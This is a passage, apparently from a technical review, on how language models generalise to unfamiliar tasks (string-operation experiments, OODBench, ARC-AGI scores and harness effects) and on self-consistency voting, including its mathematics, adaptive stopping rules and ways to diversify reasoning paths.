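The two zeros are weak evidence about reasoning, because the prompt identified each operation only by a label such as F2, without explaining it. Neither a person nor a model that had never seen F2 in training could have known what to do. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, stated the new rule in their test prompts.

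The 0.01% is more surprising. In one version, the models trained on replace–move, move–replace and move–move, and were then tested on replace–replace. For APPL, the first replacement gives NCCY and the second gives APPL again. The models wrote the reasoning correctly every time but almost always got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues think the models copied the most similar pair from training, replace–move, which would give CCYN.

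Conversely, a model trained only on replace–move and tested on move–replace wrote the wrong intermediate string every time but always got the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. For APPL, replacing first gives NCCY and moving first gives PPLA, but both lead to CCYN. The model would have scored 100% if graded only on final answers and 0% if graded on the whole response.

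To rule out such coincidences, Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string. Moving and then reversing turns APPL into ALPP, while reversing and then moving gives PPAL. Models trained on one order scored 0% on the other, for both the reasoning and the answer.

Models trained on strings of four letters likewise got nothing right on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two much larger models already trained on ordinary text, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. After learning to perform two operations in a row, neither could perform just one. The general pattern held across model designs and at temperatures from nearly 0 to 1.

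Small changes to the wording of a problem also caused failures. When the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at a rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B. Some of this fall may be unavoidable, since deleting a letter can remove information the model needs.

Models that had failed on new operations soon learned to solve them when about 3 in every 20,000 fine-tuning examples showed the missing type of problem. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models succeed only near their training data. It also suggests that the models already had most of what they needed, since so few examples could hardly have taught an entire skill. For new arrangements of letters, fine-tuning worked only if the added strings closely resembled the test strings.

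### Why the theorem does not predict failure

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem. In slightly simplified notation, it says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R_train + 2B · Δ + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where:

- R_test is the model's expected loss on the test problems.
- R_train is its average loss on the n training examples.
- B is the largest possible loss on one problem.
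- Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test problems. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

The theorem puts an upper limit on the loss. When Δ is small, a model that does well in training must also do fairly well on the test. When Δ is large, the limit is high, but the actual loss can still be low. The theorem therefore does not guarantee success on distant problems, but it does not imply failure either.

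The limit is uninformative in the cases that matter most here. The loss can never exceed B, and once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone is that large. In the test on new pairs, no training problem contained the tested pair, so Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, whether the model solves every problem or none. The distance Δ also doesn't account for shared structure, so it is as large for a new pair of familiar operations as for a task that has nothing in common with the training data.

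Another theorem, in an appendix, does predict that the chance of success falls exponentially as a task becomes more novel. But it assumes that each new letter, operation or combination independently multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the evidence for brittleness comes from the experiments rather than the mathematics.

### Two similar experiments with opposite results

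Liang and colleagues ran string experiments that look much like those of Zhao and colleagues but got very different results. After training on chains of three operations, Liang and colleagues' model solved 79.3% of chains of nine. Those longer chains had no overlap with the training data either, as measured by the distance in Zhao and colleagues' theorem.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
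|---|---|---|
| Models | From 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch; also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B |
| Operations in the main test | Two | Five |
| Different sequences in training | Three of the four possible pairs | Up to 125 sequences of three |
| Single operations as separate problems | None in the test on new pairs | In some training sets |
| What the reasoning records | Current string and remaining operation | Current string and remaining operations |
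| Result on new sequences | 0.01%; 8.5% for LLaMA3-8B and 0.01% for Qwen3-14B | 79.3% on nine steps after training on three |

Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B succeeded while the larger Qwen3-14B failed. Earlier training on ordinary text does not explain it either, since all three fine-tuned models had that.

Recording the current state cannot be the main explanation either. The examples in both papers show the current string and what remains to be done. Removing the record of remaining operations lowered the accuracy of Liang and colleagues' model but did not make it fail.

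Training on single operations as separate problems may help, but it is not essential. The model that reached 79.3% trained only on chains of three operations and did much better than one that trained only on single operations. The layout of the chains probably matters more. In Liang and colleagues' format, a three-step problem looks exactly like a two-step problem after one step, and like a one-step problem after two. The model therefore gets training on one operation at a time even when every training problem has three. In Zhao and colleagues' format, the result of the first operation always goes in the reasoning and the result of the second in the answer, so every problem has the same shape.

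The other likely cause is variety. With only three pairs to learn, a model can learn a separate response to each without learning what "replace" does regardless of the operation next to it. That would also explain why the fine-tuned models could not perform a single operation by itself. With up to 125 sequences, learning the five operations is much simpler than learning each sequence.

The layout and the number of sequences both differ, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. An experiment could separate them by starting with Zhao and colleagues' three pairs, gradually adding operations and sequences, and then repeating the process with the other layout. Until someone runs it, the 0.01% is best read as a result obtained after very narrow training.

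### Unfamiliar objects in photographs

Image researchers face the same problem of secret training data. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) estimate what is unfamiliar instead of trying to prove it was absent from training. They look for common objects in unusual circumstances. Some objects have little to do with the main subject of the picture, and others look unusual, for example because a key part is missing.

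To find such objects, they use models that score how well an image matches a caption. If several of these models give an object an unusually low score for its image, it goes into the hard group. If their scores conflict, it goes into the easier one. People then check the selection. The resulting set has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 22,000 of them in the easier group. Another series of questions moves from recognising an object to counting and then to logical reasoning.

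Ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text, did notably worse on these objects than on ordinary ones, even though the types of object were common. Part of this drop comes from the method, which selects objects that other image models already match poorly. Lin and colleagues also compared their images with the training data of open models and found negligible overlap in meaning. The benchmark mainly reveals failures of perception. Step-by-step reasoning may help a model count objects it has detected, but it is less likely to help with objects the model missed.

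### Puzzles with rules to infer

ARC-AGI, run by the non-profit ARC Prize, is the best-known test of whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns one grid into the other in each pair. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to recolour the largest shape. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The pairs show only results, without the reasoning steps, so they are not worked examples.

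ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to experiment to learn how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player takes relative to humans, so finishing a game by trying everything earns a low score.

These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* as of 20 November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
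|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (Astra and Sol) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | Not listed |

Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks have risen rapidly. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, reports that in late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score that ARC Prize (2025) had verified for a commercial model by December 2025, at 37.6%. The leading models now score over 90%.

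These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only repeat patterns close to their training data. They count against extending Zhao and colleagues' findings to the strongest current models, though they do not refute those findings for the narrow models the team trained itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash does well on ARC-AGI-1 but scores only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can infer rules from grids cannot always discover them through play.

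### Separating reasoning from memory, tools and training

A high ARC-AGI score measures more than written reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides unusually detailed evidence because it reports results for the same model at six levels of reasoning effort and in two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game).

In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's version, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so earlier work remains usable.

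| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points, although low effort did worse than none. With the Provider Adapter, every effort level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, so extra reasoning made little difference. Switching to the Provider Adapter with effort set to none added 61.5 points, more than twice the gain from maximum effort in the standard harness.

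At the "none" setting, the model could still write notes in the standard harness, and Lei and colleagues found that models often reason in their visible answers when their reasoning mode is off. The table therefore shows the effect of additional hidden reasoning, not of written reasoning in general. The large gain at "none" presumably comes from access to the earlier conversation, since the setting leaves little or no hidden reasoning to preserve.

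An earlier model shows the same dependence on memory. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning between actions and had its older context compressed. The official harness discarded the reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to work out the game's rules again on every turn, unless it has put them in its notes. This matches the theory that written steps help because later steps can use their results.

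ARC Prize defended its official setup by arguing that a standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Its two harnesses measure different things, so mixing their scores can mislead. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. The technology site TNW corrected this comparison in its own coverage with *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard can mislead in the same way, because it gives one score per model without naming the harness.

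Astra's notes resemble the state records that helped in Liang and colleagues' experiments. In one game, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and which way the player is facing. It also developed a shorthand for planned moves. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

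Tools also add to what a model can do. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where the guards would go. ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who took the test had no code or notes. The scores in the table of reasoning effort do not come from this test.

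Some results come from work aimed specifically at the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. At the end of 2025, the company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle with a system built around Gemini 3 Pro that repeatedly refined its answers. The best commercial model without such additions scored 37.6% at the time. These results are better evidence of what a specialised system can do than of how a general model would handle a new kind of task.

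General models may also have had relevant practice. The four leading AI companies all reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models in 2025, which gave them a reason to train on similar puzzles. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but the model can still become familiar with that type of puzzle. The games are also simpler than most real tasks, because the same action always has the same effect and every game has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that Astra's results are real progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that the model has artificial general intelligence.

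## How voting over several reasoning paths works

Most of the tests on unfamiliar tasks scored one reasoning path per question. Self-consistency samples several paths and returns the most frequent answer, so a slip in one path need not decide the result. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who devised plan-and-solve prompting.)

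### The procedure

The method takes three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers, with worked examples or with an instruction alone.
2. Sample m outputs at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning paths differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each output and return the one that occurs most often.

If aᵢ is the answer at the end of path i, the result is

â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

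where the sum runs over the m paths and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if path i ends in answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and "arg max" picks the answer with the highest count. The reasoning itself has no further role.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled path calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. If a third sample had repeated the greedy mistake and answered 40, the answer 25 would still have won by two votes to one.

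Greedy decoding follows a single path, while a vote combines all the paths that lead to the same answer. Suppose one path to 40 has a probability of 20%, and four different paths to 25 have a probability of 12% each. The likeliest path gives 40, but the likeliest answer is 25, at 48%. In general, the probability of an answer is a sum over every piece of reasoning r that could come before it:

P(a | question) = Σᵣ P(r, a | question)

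Nobody can list all the possible paths, so the method estimates the sum from the share of samples that end in a.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its path. On GSM8K with PaLM, weighting by the average probability per token scored 74.1%, about the same as the 74.4% from a plain count. These weights were nearly equal, so the model's probabilities did little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. Weighting by the probability of the whole text, which tends to penalise longer solutions, scored only 59.9%.

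A plain count of the answers works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, as it can with numbers, multiple-choice letters and short phrases. Two essays will almost never match exactly. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to measure whether two responses agree.

### Results from 2022

The main experiments used the worked examples of Wei and colleagues, with 40 sampled paths per question and results averaged over ten runs. These are the scores on GSM8K:

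| Model and prompt | One greedy path | Vote over 40 paths |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, worked examples | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001), worked examples | 14.6% | 23.4% |
| LaMDA, worked examples | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM, worked examples | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002), worked examples | 60.1% | 78.0% |
| PaLM, zero-shot chain-of-thought | 43.0% | 69.2% |

Voting produced its largest gain, 26.2 points, with the zero-shot instruction. Voting without any examples also beat a single greedy path with eight worked examples, though it required 40 runs. These results are encouraging for someone who has no examples for a new task, but they come from one model on one set of ordinary word problems.

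Gains from voting were smaller on tasks that need less calculation. PaLM's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA. Accuracy usually levelled off quickly as the number of paths grew, so Wang and colleagues recommend starting with 5 or 10 paths.

Voting could also make up for accuracy lost to written reasoning. On e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% with direct answering, 81.0% with one chain of thought and 88.4% with a vote over many chains. Each direct answer came from a single greedy run, so this comparison doesn't show whether voting did better because of the reasoning or the extra runs.

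Voting also made mistakes in the worked examples matter less. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the examples' reasoning with random ones, LaMDA's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 17.1% to 14.9%. Voting over 40 paths with the same faulty examples raised it to 23.4%.

Strong models now leave little room for improvement on these benchmarks. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on MATH-500 with one path, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. These gains amount to only a few questions. A second model read the paths and chose the most consistent answer, so the test did not measure simple vote counting. Loo recommends reserving the method for problems that a model does not reliably solve in one attempt, which could well include unfamiliar ones.

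### Other ways to use many samples

Running a model 40 times takes about 40 times as much computation as running it once, so the method should also outperform other ways of using the extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared it with several of these alternatives.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the likeliest partial texts at each step and returns the likeliest complete text it finds. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, UL2's accuracy with beam search fell from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten, while voting over ten sampled paths scored 25.3%. The gap was much smaller on MultiArith, where beam search scored 11.3% with ten beams and voting scored 12.3% with ten sampled paths. With five beams or paths, beam search was slightly ahead on MultiArith. Voting over ten beam search outputs scored 21.2% on AQuA and 11.4% on MultiArith, worse than voting over ten sampled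 paths. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the texts that beam search produces.

The same experiment helps separate the effect of voting from that of sampling. With UL2, a single sampled path scored 19.7% on AQuA and 9.5% on MultiArith, lower than the 23.6% and 10.7% for a single greedy path. The improvement therefore came from combining the answers. This may not hold for reasoning models, some of which get stuck in loops when they decode greedily.

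Another way to produce several reasoning paths is to vary the prompt and decode greedily each time. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 17.1% with one prompt, 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the worked examples, and 18.6% with a vote over three different sets of examples. Sampling 40 paths from a single prompt and voting gave 27.7%, so reordering the examples apparently changed the reasoning much less than sampling did.

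A third comparison sampled the same number of outputs but kept only the one to which the model gave the highest probability. With code-davinci-001, this improved accuracy much less than voting did. Keeping only one output ignores cases where many individually less likely paths agree on an answer.

### Longer problems than the examples showed

One test is directly relevant to unfamiliar tasks. The model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so "Elon Musk" becomes "nk". The worked examples had two words, while the test questions had four. PaLM could already solve the two-word version perfectly. The table also shows a similar test with coins, where the examples had two possible flips and the questions had four:

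| Model | Letters: one path | Letters: 40 votes | Coin: one path | Coin: 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| LaMDA | 8.2% | 8.2% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 7.8% | 10.0% | 71.4% | 75.9% |
| PaLM | 65.8% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 70.4% | 73.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Voting helped the two strongest models on the letter task with longer names, but less than on GSM8K. It removed about 15% of PaLM's errors on the letter task and 41% on GSM8K, compared with 10% and 45% for code-davinci-002. One possible explanation is that models tend to repeat the same mistake when they extend a procedure to inputs longer than those in their examples, but the two tasks also differ in many other ways.

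Voting cannot help a model that lacks the ability to do a task. If the model never produces the right answer, that answer gets no votes, however many times the model runs. UL2's score of zero on the letter task fits this. Its 50.4% on the coin task is no better than guessing, and voting over random guesses does not make them more accurate.

Voting can raise accuracy even when a model's accuracy is low, as code-davinci-001 shows. A model that averages 8% may solve many different questions, each in a small share of its attempts. Voting can then correctly answer those where the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

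### What more votes converge on

Each run starts from the same prompt, samples at random and does not see the other runs, so the answers to a given question are independent draws from one set of probabilities. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, and the winner is almost certain to be the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, call voting a "mode amplifier" for this reason, the mode being the most likely answer.

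The independence holds only for a given question. Across questions, right answers cluster because some questions are easy for a model and others are hard. Of the two imaginary models that average 70%, one always solves the same questions, and voting does nothing for it. The other has a 70% chance on every question, and voting over 25 paths raises that to at least 98%, even if all its wrong answers to a question are the same. Its chance of five correct answers in a row also rises, from 17% to about 92%, if each answer is a vote over 25 paths. The average score alone is therefore not enough to predict how much voting will help.

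The right answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. As *Slim-SC* (2025) points out, it only has to be more likely than each wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. The other 60% might consist of six different wrong answers at 10% each, or of one wrong answer at 50% and another at 10%. With ties broken at random, the chance that the vote gives the right answer is:

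| Wrong answers | 1 path | 3 paths | 40 paths | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 10% each | 40% | 47% | about 99% | 100% |
| One at 50%, one at 10% | 40% | 39% | about 25% | 0% |

The model is equally accurate on a single run in both cases, but voting raises its accuracy in one and lowers it in the other. This depends partly on the type of question. A wrong calculation can produce many different numbers, so the wrong votes may be spread over many answers. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, so voting helps only if each run has a more than 50% chance of being right.

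An unfamiliar rule can lead many reasoning paths to the same wrong answer, even when the answer is a number. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic on the base-9 apples problem will write 9 on every path, however its steps differ. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that more sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily help, since *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that wrong answers match more often when a model's reasoning mode is on.

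### How quickly the vote settles

The speed depends on the gap between the two leading answers. Let p be the probability of the right answer, q the probability of the most likely wrong answer, and w the number of possible wrong answers. If p is larger than q, Li and Long show that

chance of a wrong result after b votes ≤ w · (1 − (√p − √q)²)ᵇ

In the case with scattered errors, p is 0.4, q is 0.1 and w is 6, so the limit is 6 × 0.9ᵇ. That is about 9% for 40 votes and less than 0.02% for 100. The limit overestimates the risk, since the actual chance of a wrong result after 40 votes is about 1%.

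If a wrong answer leads, the same expression without w gives an upper bound on the chance that the vote gives the right answer. With 50% for the wrong answer and 40% for the right one, the bound is roughly 0.9944ᵇ, which is 80% for 40 votes and 0.4% for 1,000. The decline is still exponential, but much slower because the two percentages are so close. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026), which reviews work on this question, describes the number of samples that voting needs as depending on the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many samples.

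Another way to describe the limits of voting is to treat an answer's share of the votes as an estimate of whether it is right. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the average squared error of this estimate into two parts:

p(1 − p) / n + (p − c)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives the answer, n is the number of samples, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only the first part shrinks with more samples. If a right answer has a probability of 40%, the parts are 0.24/n and 0.36, so 40 samples reduce the first to 0.006.

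This formula measures how well vote shares reflect correctness, not whether the vote picks the right answer. When errors are scattered, 40 votes pick the right answer about 99% of the time, even though the second part of the error remains 0.36.

### When accuracy rises and then falls

A benchmark usually contains some questions on which the right answer is the model's likeliest and some on which it isn't. More votes help with the former and hurt with the latter, so the overall score can move in either direction. Imagine a benchmark of questions with two options each, where the model has an 80% chance of being right on half of them and a 30% chance on the other half:

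| Votes | Accuracy on the 80% questions | Accuracy on the 30% questions | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 55.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% | 54.0% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 1.7% | 50.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

As the number of votes increases, the overall score rises slightly, peaks at three votes and then falls towards 50%. The results on individual questions change much more. Voting makes the model's answers more repeatable, so at 25 votes it is almost always right on half of the questions and almost always wrong on the rest.

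Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, explain the peak by working out what two additional votes do. Going from one vote to three changes the result only if both new votes disagree with the original one. A wrong answer then becomes right with probability (1 − p)p², and a right answer becomes wrong with probability p(1 − p)². The difference is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is a gain of 9.6 points for the 80% questions and a loss of 8.4 for the 30% questions. In general, going from 2M − 1 votes to 2M + 1 changes accuracy in proportion to [p(1 − p)]ᴹ (2p − 1). The product p(1 − p) is 0.16 for the easier questions and 0.21 for the harder ones, so the gains fade faster than the losses. From three votes to five, the gain is only 4.6 points while the loss is 5.3, and the overall score starts to fall.

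If α is the share of easier questions, p₁ the chance of a right answer on them and p₂ the chance on the harder ones, the best number of votes in a case like this is approximately

K* = 2 · log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

For the example, this gives 2.98, or three votes. Chen and colleagues also simulated benchmarks where the model had a 65% chance of answering the easier questions correctly and a 10% chance on the harder ones. On these, accuracy could instead fall at first and then recover. The model is so likely to be wrong on the harder questions that after a few votes its accuracy on them has little further to fall, while its accuracy on the easier ones keeps improving for longer.

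Accuracy also rose and then fell with a real model, GPT-3.5, as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000 on 500 four-option questions about whether evidence supports a claim. On one question, the model gave the right answer 67% of the time, so voting made it more reliable. On another, it gave the right answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so with enough votes, voting always chose the wrong answer.

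This pattern is possible but not typical. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) reports that accuracy rises with more votes, with few exceptions. In its tests, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B kept improving between 10 and 100 votes on four benchmarks. Loo saw a slight decline for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MATH-500 beyond 15 paths, and argues that extra paths add noise to problems the model already solves. But if a model nearly always gets a question right, counting more votes would not make the result less accurate. The decline could instead come from harder questions, from the model that chose among the paths, or from chance, since the test had only 250 questions.

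Finding the best number of votes requires questions with known answers, as does finding the best wording. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to results for between 2 and 100 calls, and it predicted accuracy well for other numbers of calls. The best-scoring setting in such a search also tends to look better than it is. When Li and Long compared 25 combinations of prompt, temperature and number of votes on GSM8K, a standard 95% upper limit on the best-scoring combination's error rate was too low in 22.5% of their trials, instead of the intended 5%.

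### Stopping when the lead is clear

Taking a fixed number of samples wastes computation on questions where the model always gives the same answer. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that takes one sample at a time and stops when more samples are unlikely to change the most common answer.

Their main rule uses only the two most frequent answers, which have v₁ and v₂ votes. It starts by assuming that the leader's true share of the votes between them is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After the votes come in, a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1 describes the plausible values. The rule stops sampling once the probability that the share is above one half exceeds 95%. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) interprets this probability as the chance that the leader would keep its majority after unlimited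 further sampling.

| Votes for the leader | Votes for the runner-up | Probability that the leader is truly ahead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 93.8% | Continue |
| 4 | 0 | 96.9% | Stop |
| 5 | 1 | 93.8% | Continue |
| 6 | 1 | 96.5% | Stop |
| 4 | 4 | 50.0% | Continue |

Sampling stops if the first four answers are identical, but when the vote is close it continues up to a limit, which was 40 samples in most of the experiments. Across 17 datasets and three models, the method needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average, and up to 7.9 times fewer, while average accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The savings depended on how consistent a model's answers were. GPT-3.5 needed 10 samples on average, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed about 22.

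Reasoning models also benefit. Komiyama and colleagues use a similar rule that allows for answers the model has not yet given, since the number of possible answers isn't known in advance. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of three samples matched the accuracy of a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. Token use fell proportionally less than the number of samples, because sampling stops earliest on easy problems, which tend to have short solutions, and much of the token use is on the hard problems that remain.

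Simpler rules can also work well. Li and Long stopped sampling from Qwen2.5-7B once one answer led by three votes, with a maximum of nine votes. On GSM8K, this matched the accuracy of 17 votes with 21% of the tokens. They also used the first few answers to each question to decide how many more to sample. With a target average of nine samples per question, the method made 42 errors instead of 44 and used 6% fewer tokens. With a target of five, it did worse than giving every question five samples, because the first three had already used most of the budget.

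The rule can also consider the model's confidence in each path. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this reduced the computation for voting on GSM8K by about 70% for Gemma-3-4B compared with a fixed number of samples. In a separate comparison with a rule that only counts votes, it reduced computation for Gemma3-27B by about 41%, while accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.5%.

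If the vote can stop after any sample, a short run of bad luck can end it too soon. If a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the first four samples will all be wrong about 2.6% of the time, and the rule will stop there. Newer methods reviewed in *Adaptive Self-Consistency* use statistical tests that remain valid however often one checks the count.

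Even a more careful test of this kind shows only which answer leads. A model that answers 9 to the base-9 question every time will meet the stopping rule after four samples, the minimum.

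## Ways to make reasoning paths differ

Taking more samples from one prompt does not change which answer the model is most likely to give. To change that, a user has to generate the reasoning paths differently, for example by raising the temperature, rewording the question, asking for a particular method or adding a second model. All of these can make the paths more varied, but only some kinds of variety affect the outcome of a vote.

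### Wording, method and final answer

Reasoning paths can differ in wording, method or final answer. For the apples question, "23 − 20 = 3" and "3 apples are left after lunch" differ only in wording. Working out the net loss of 14 first, then subtracting it from 23, is a different method. Neither difference affects a vote, because all these paths end in 9. A path that uses the ordinary method but stops too early and answers 3 does change the count. Variety in wording or method therefore affects a vote only if it changes how often each answer occurs.

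Researchers measure the three kinds in different ways. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety in wording by counting the distinct short word sequences in a set of outputs, relative to the number expected by chance. They measured variety in meaning by turning each output into a list of numbers that represents its content and averaging the distances between pairs. The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a story-writing test, later training of an Olmo 3 model raised its variety in wording from 0.23 to 0.80 but lowered its variety in meaning from 0.54 to 0.20.

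Variety in method is harder to measure. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, used a language model to judge whether two pieces of reasoning make the same mathematical point, and grouped those that do. They then counted the groups and measured how evenly the samples were spread among them. Two people checked 100 of the model's judgements and found five errors.

Final answers are the easiest to compare. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* counts the distinct answers and also uses a collision index, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If n answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is

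C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six paths get the base-9 apples question wrong, with three answering 9, two answering 3 and one answering 14. The index is (6 + 2 + 0) / 30, or about 0.27. If all six answered 9, the index would be 1. A low index is good for voting because the errors are spread across different answers.

### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature is the simplest option where a model allows it, but it seems to do little for the accuracy of a vote. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took a vote among GPT-3.5's answers at each of three temperatures (0.7, 0.9 and 1.0). Accuracy was 49% at all three on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU. On a sample of about 64 questions from AQuA, it was 68%, 68% and 64%, a drop of only two or three questions.

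Temperature can matter more for coverage, or pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew 1,024 samples per question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. Across four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, coverage from all the temperatures combined was on average 7.3 points higher than from 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.6, but the combined set had about 12 times as many samples.

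A fairer comparison used Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. Increasing the number of samples at a single temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, excluding correct answers that GPT-5 judged to come from invalid reasoning. Spreading a similar number of samples over many temperatures solved two more problems, raising coverage by 6.7 percentage points.

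These extra successes can be extremely rare. Qwen3-4B solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none of 1,024 at 0.9. That difference could easily be chance, since a model that averages two successes in 1,024 attempts would have none about 13% of the time. Two right answers among 1,024 would not win a vote, so mixing temperatures is more useful to someone who can check each answer. It barely lowers accuracy per path, because average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature tested.

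### Rewording the question

Zhou and colleagues' main method varies the question instead. The model first writes several paraphrases, then answers each one several times, and all the answers go into one vote. They kept the total at 40 reasoning paths, so eight paraphrases got five paths each. These are GPT-3.5's results with zero-shot chain-of-thought:

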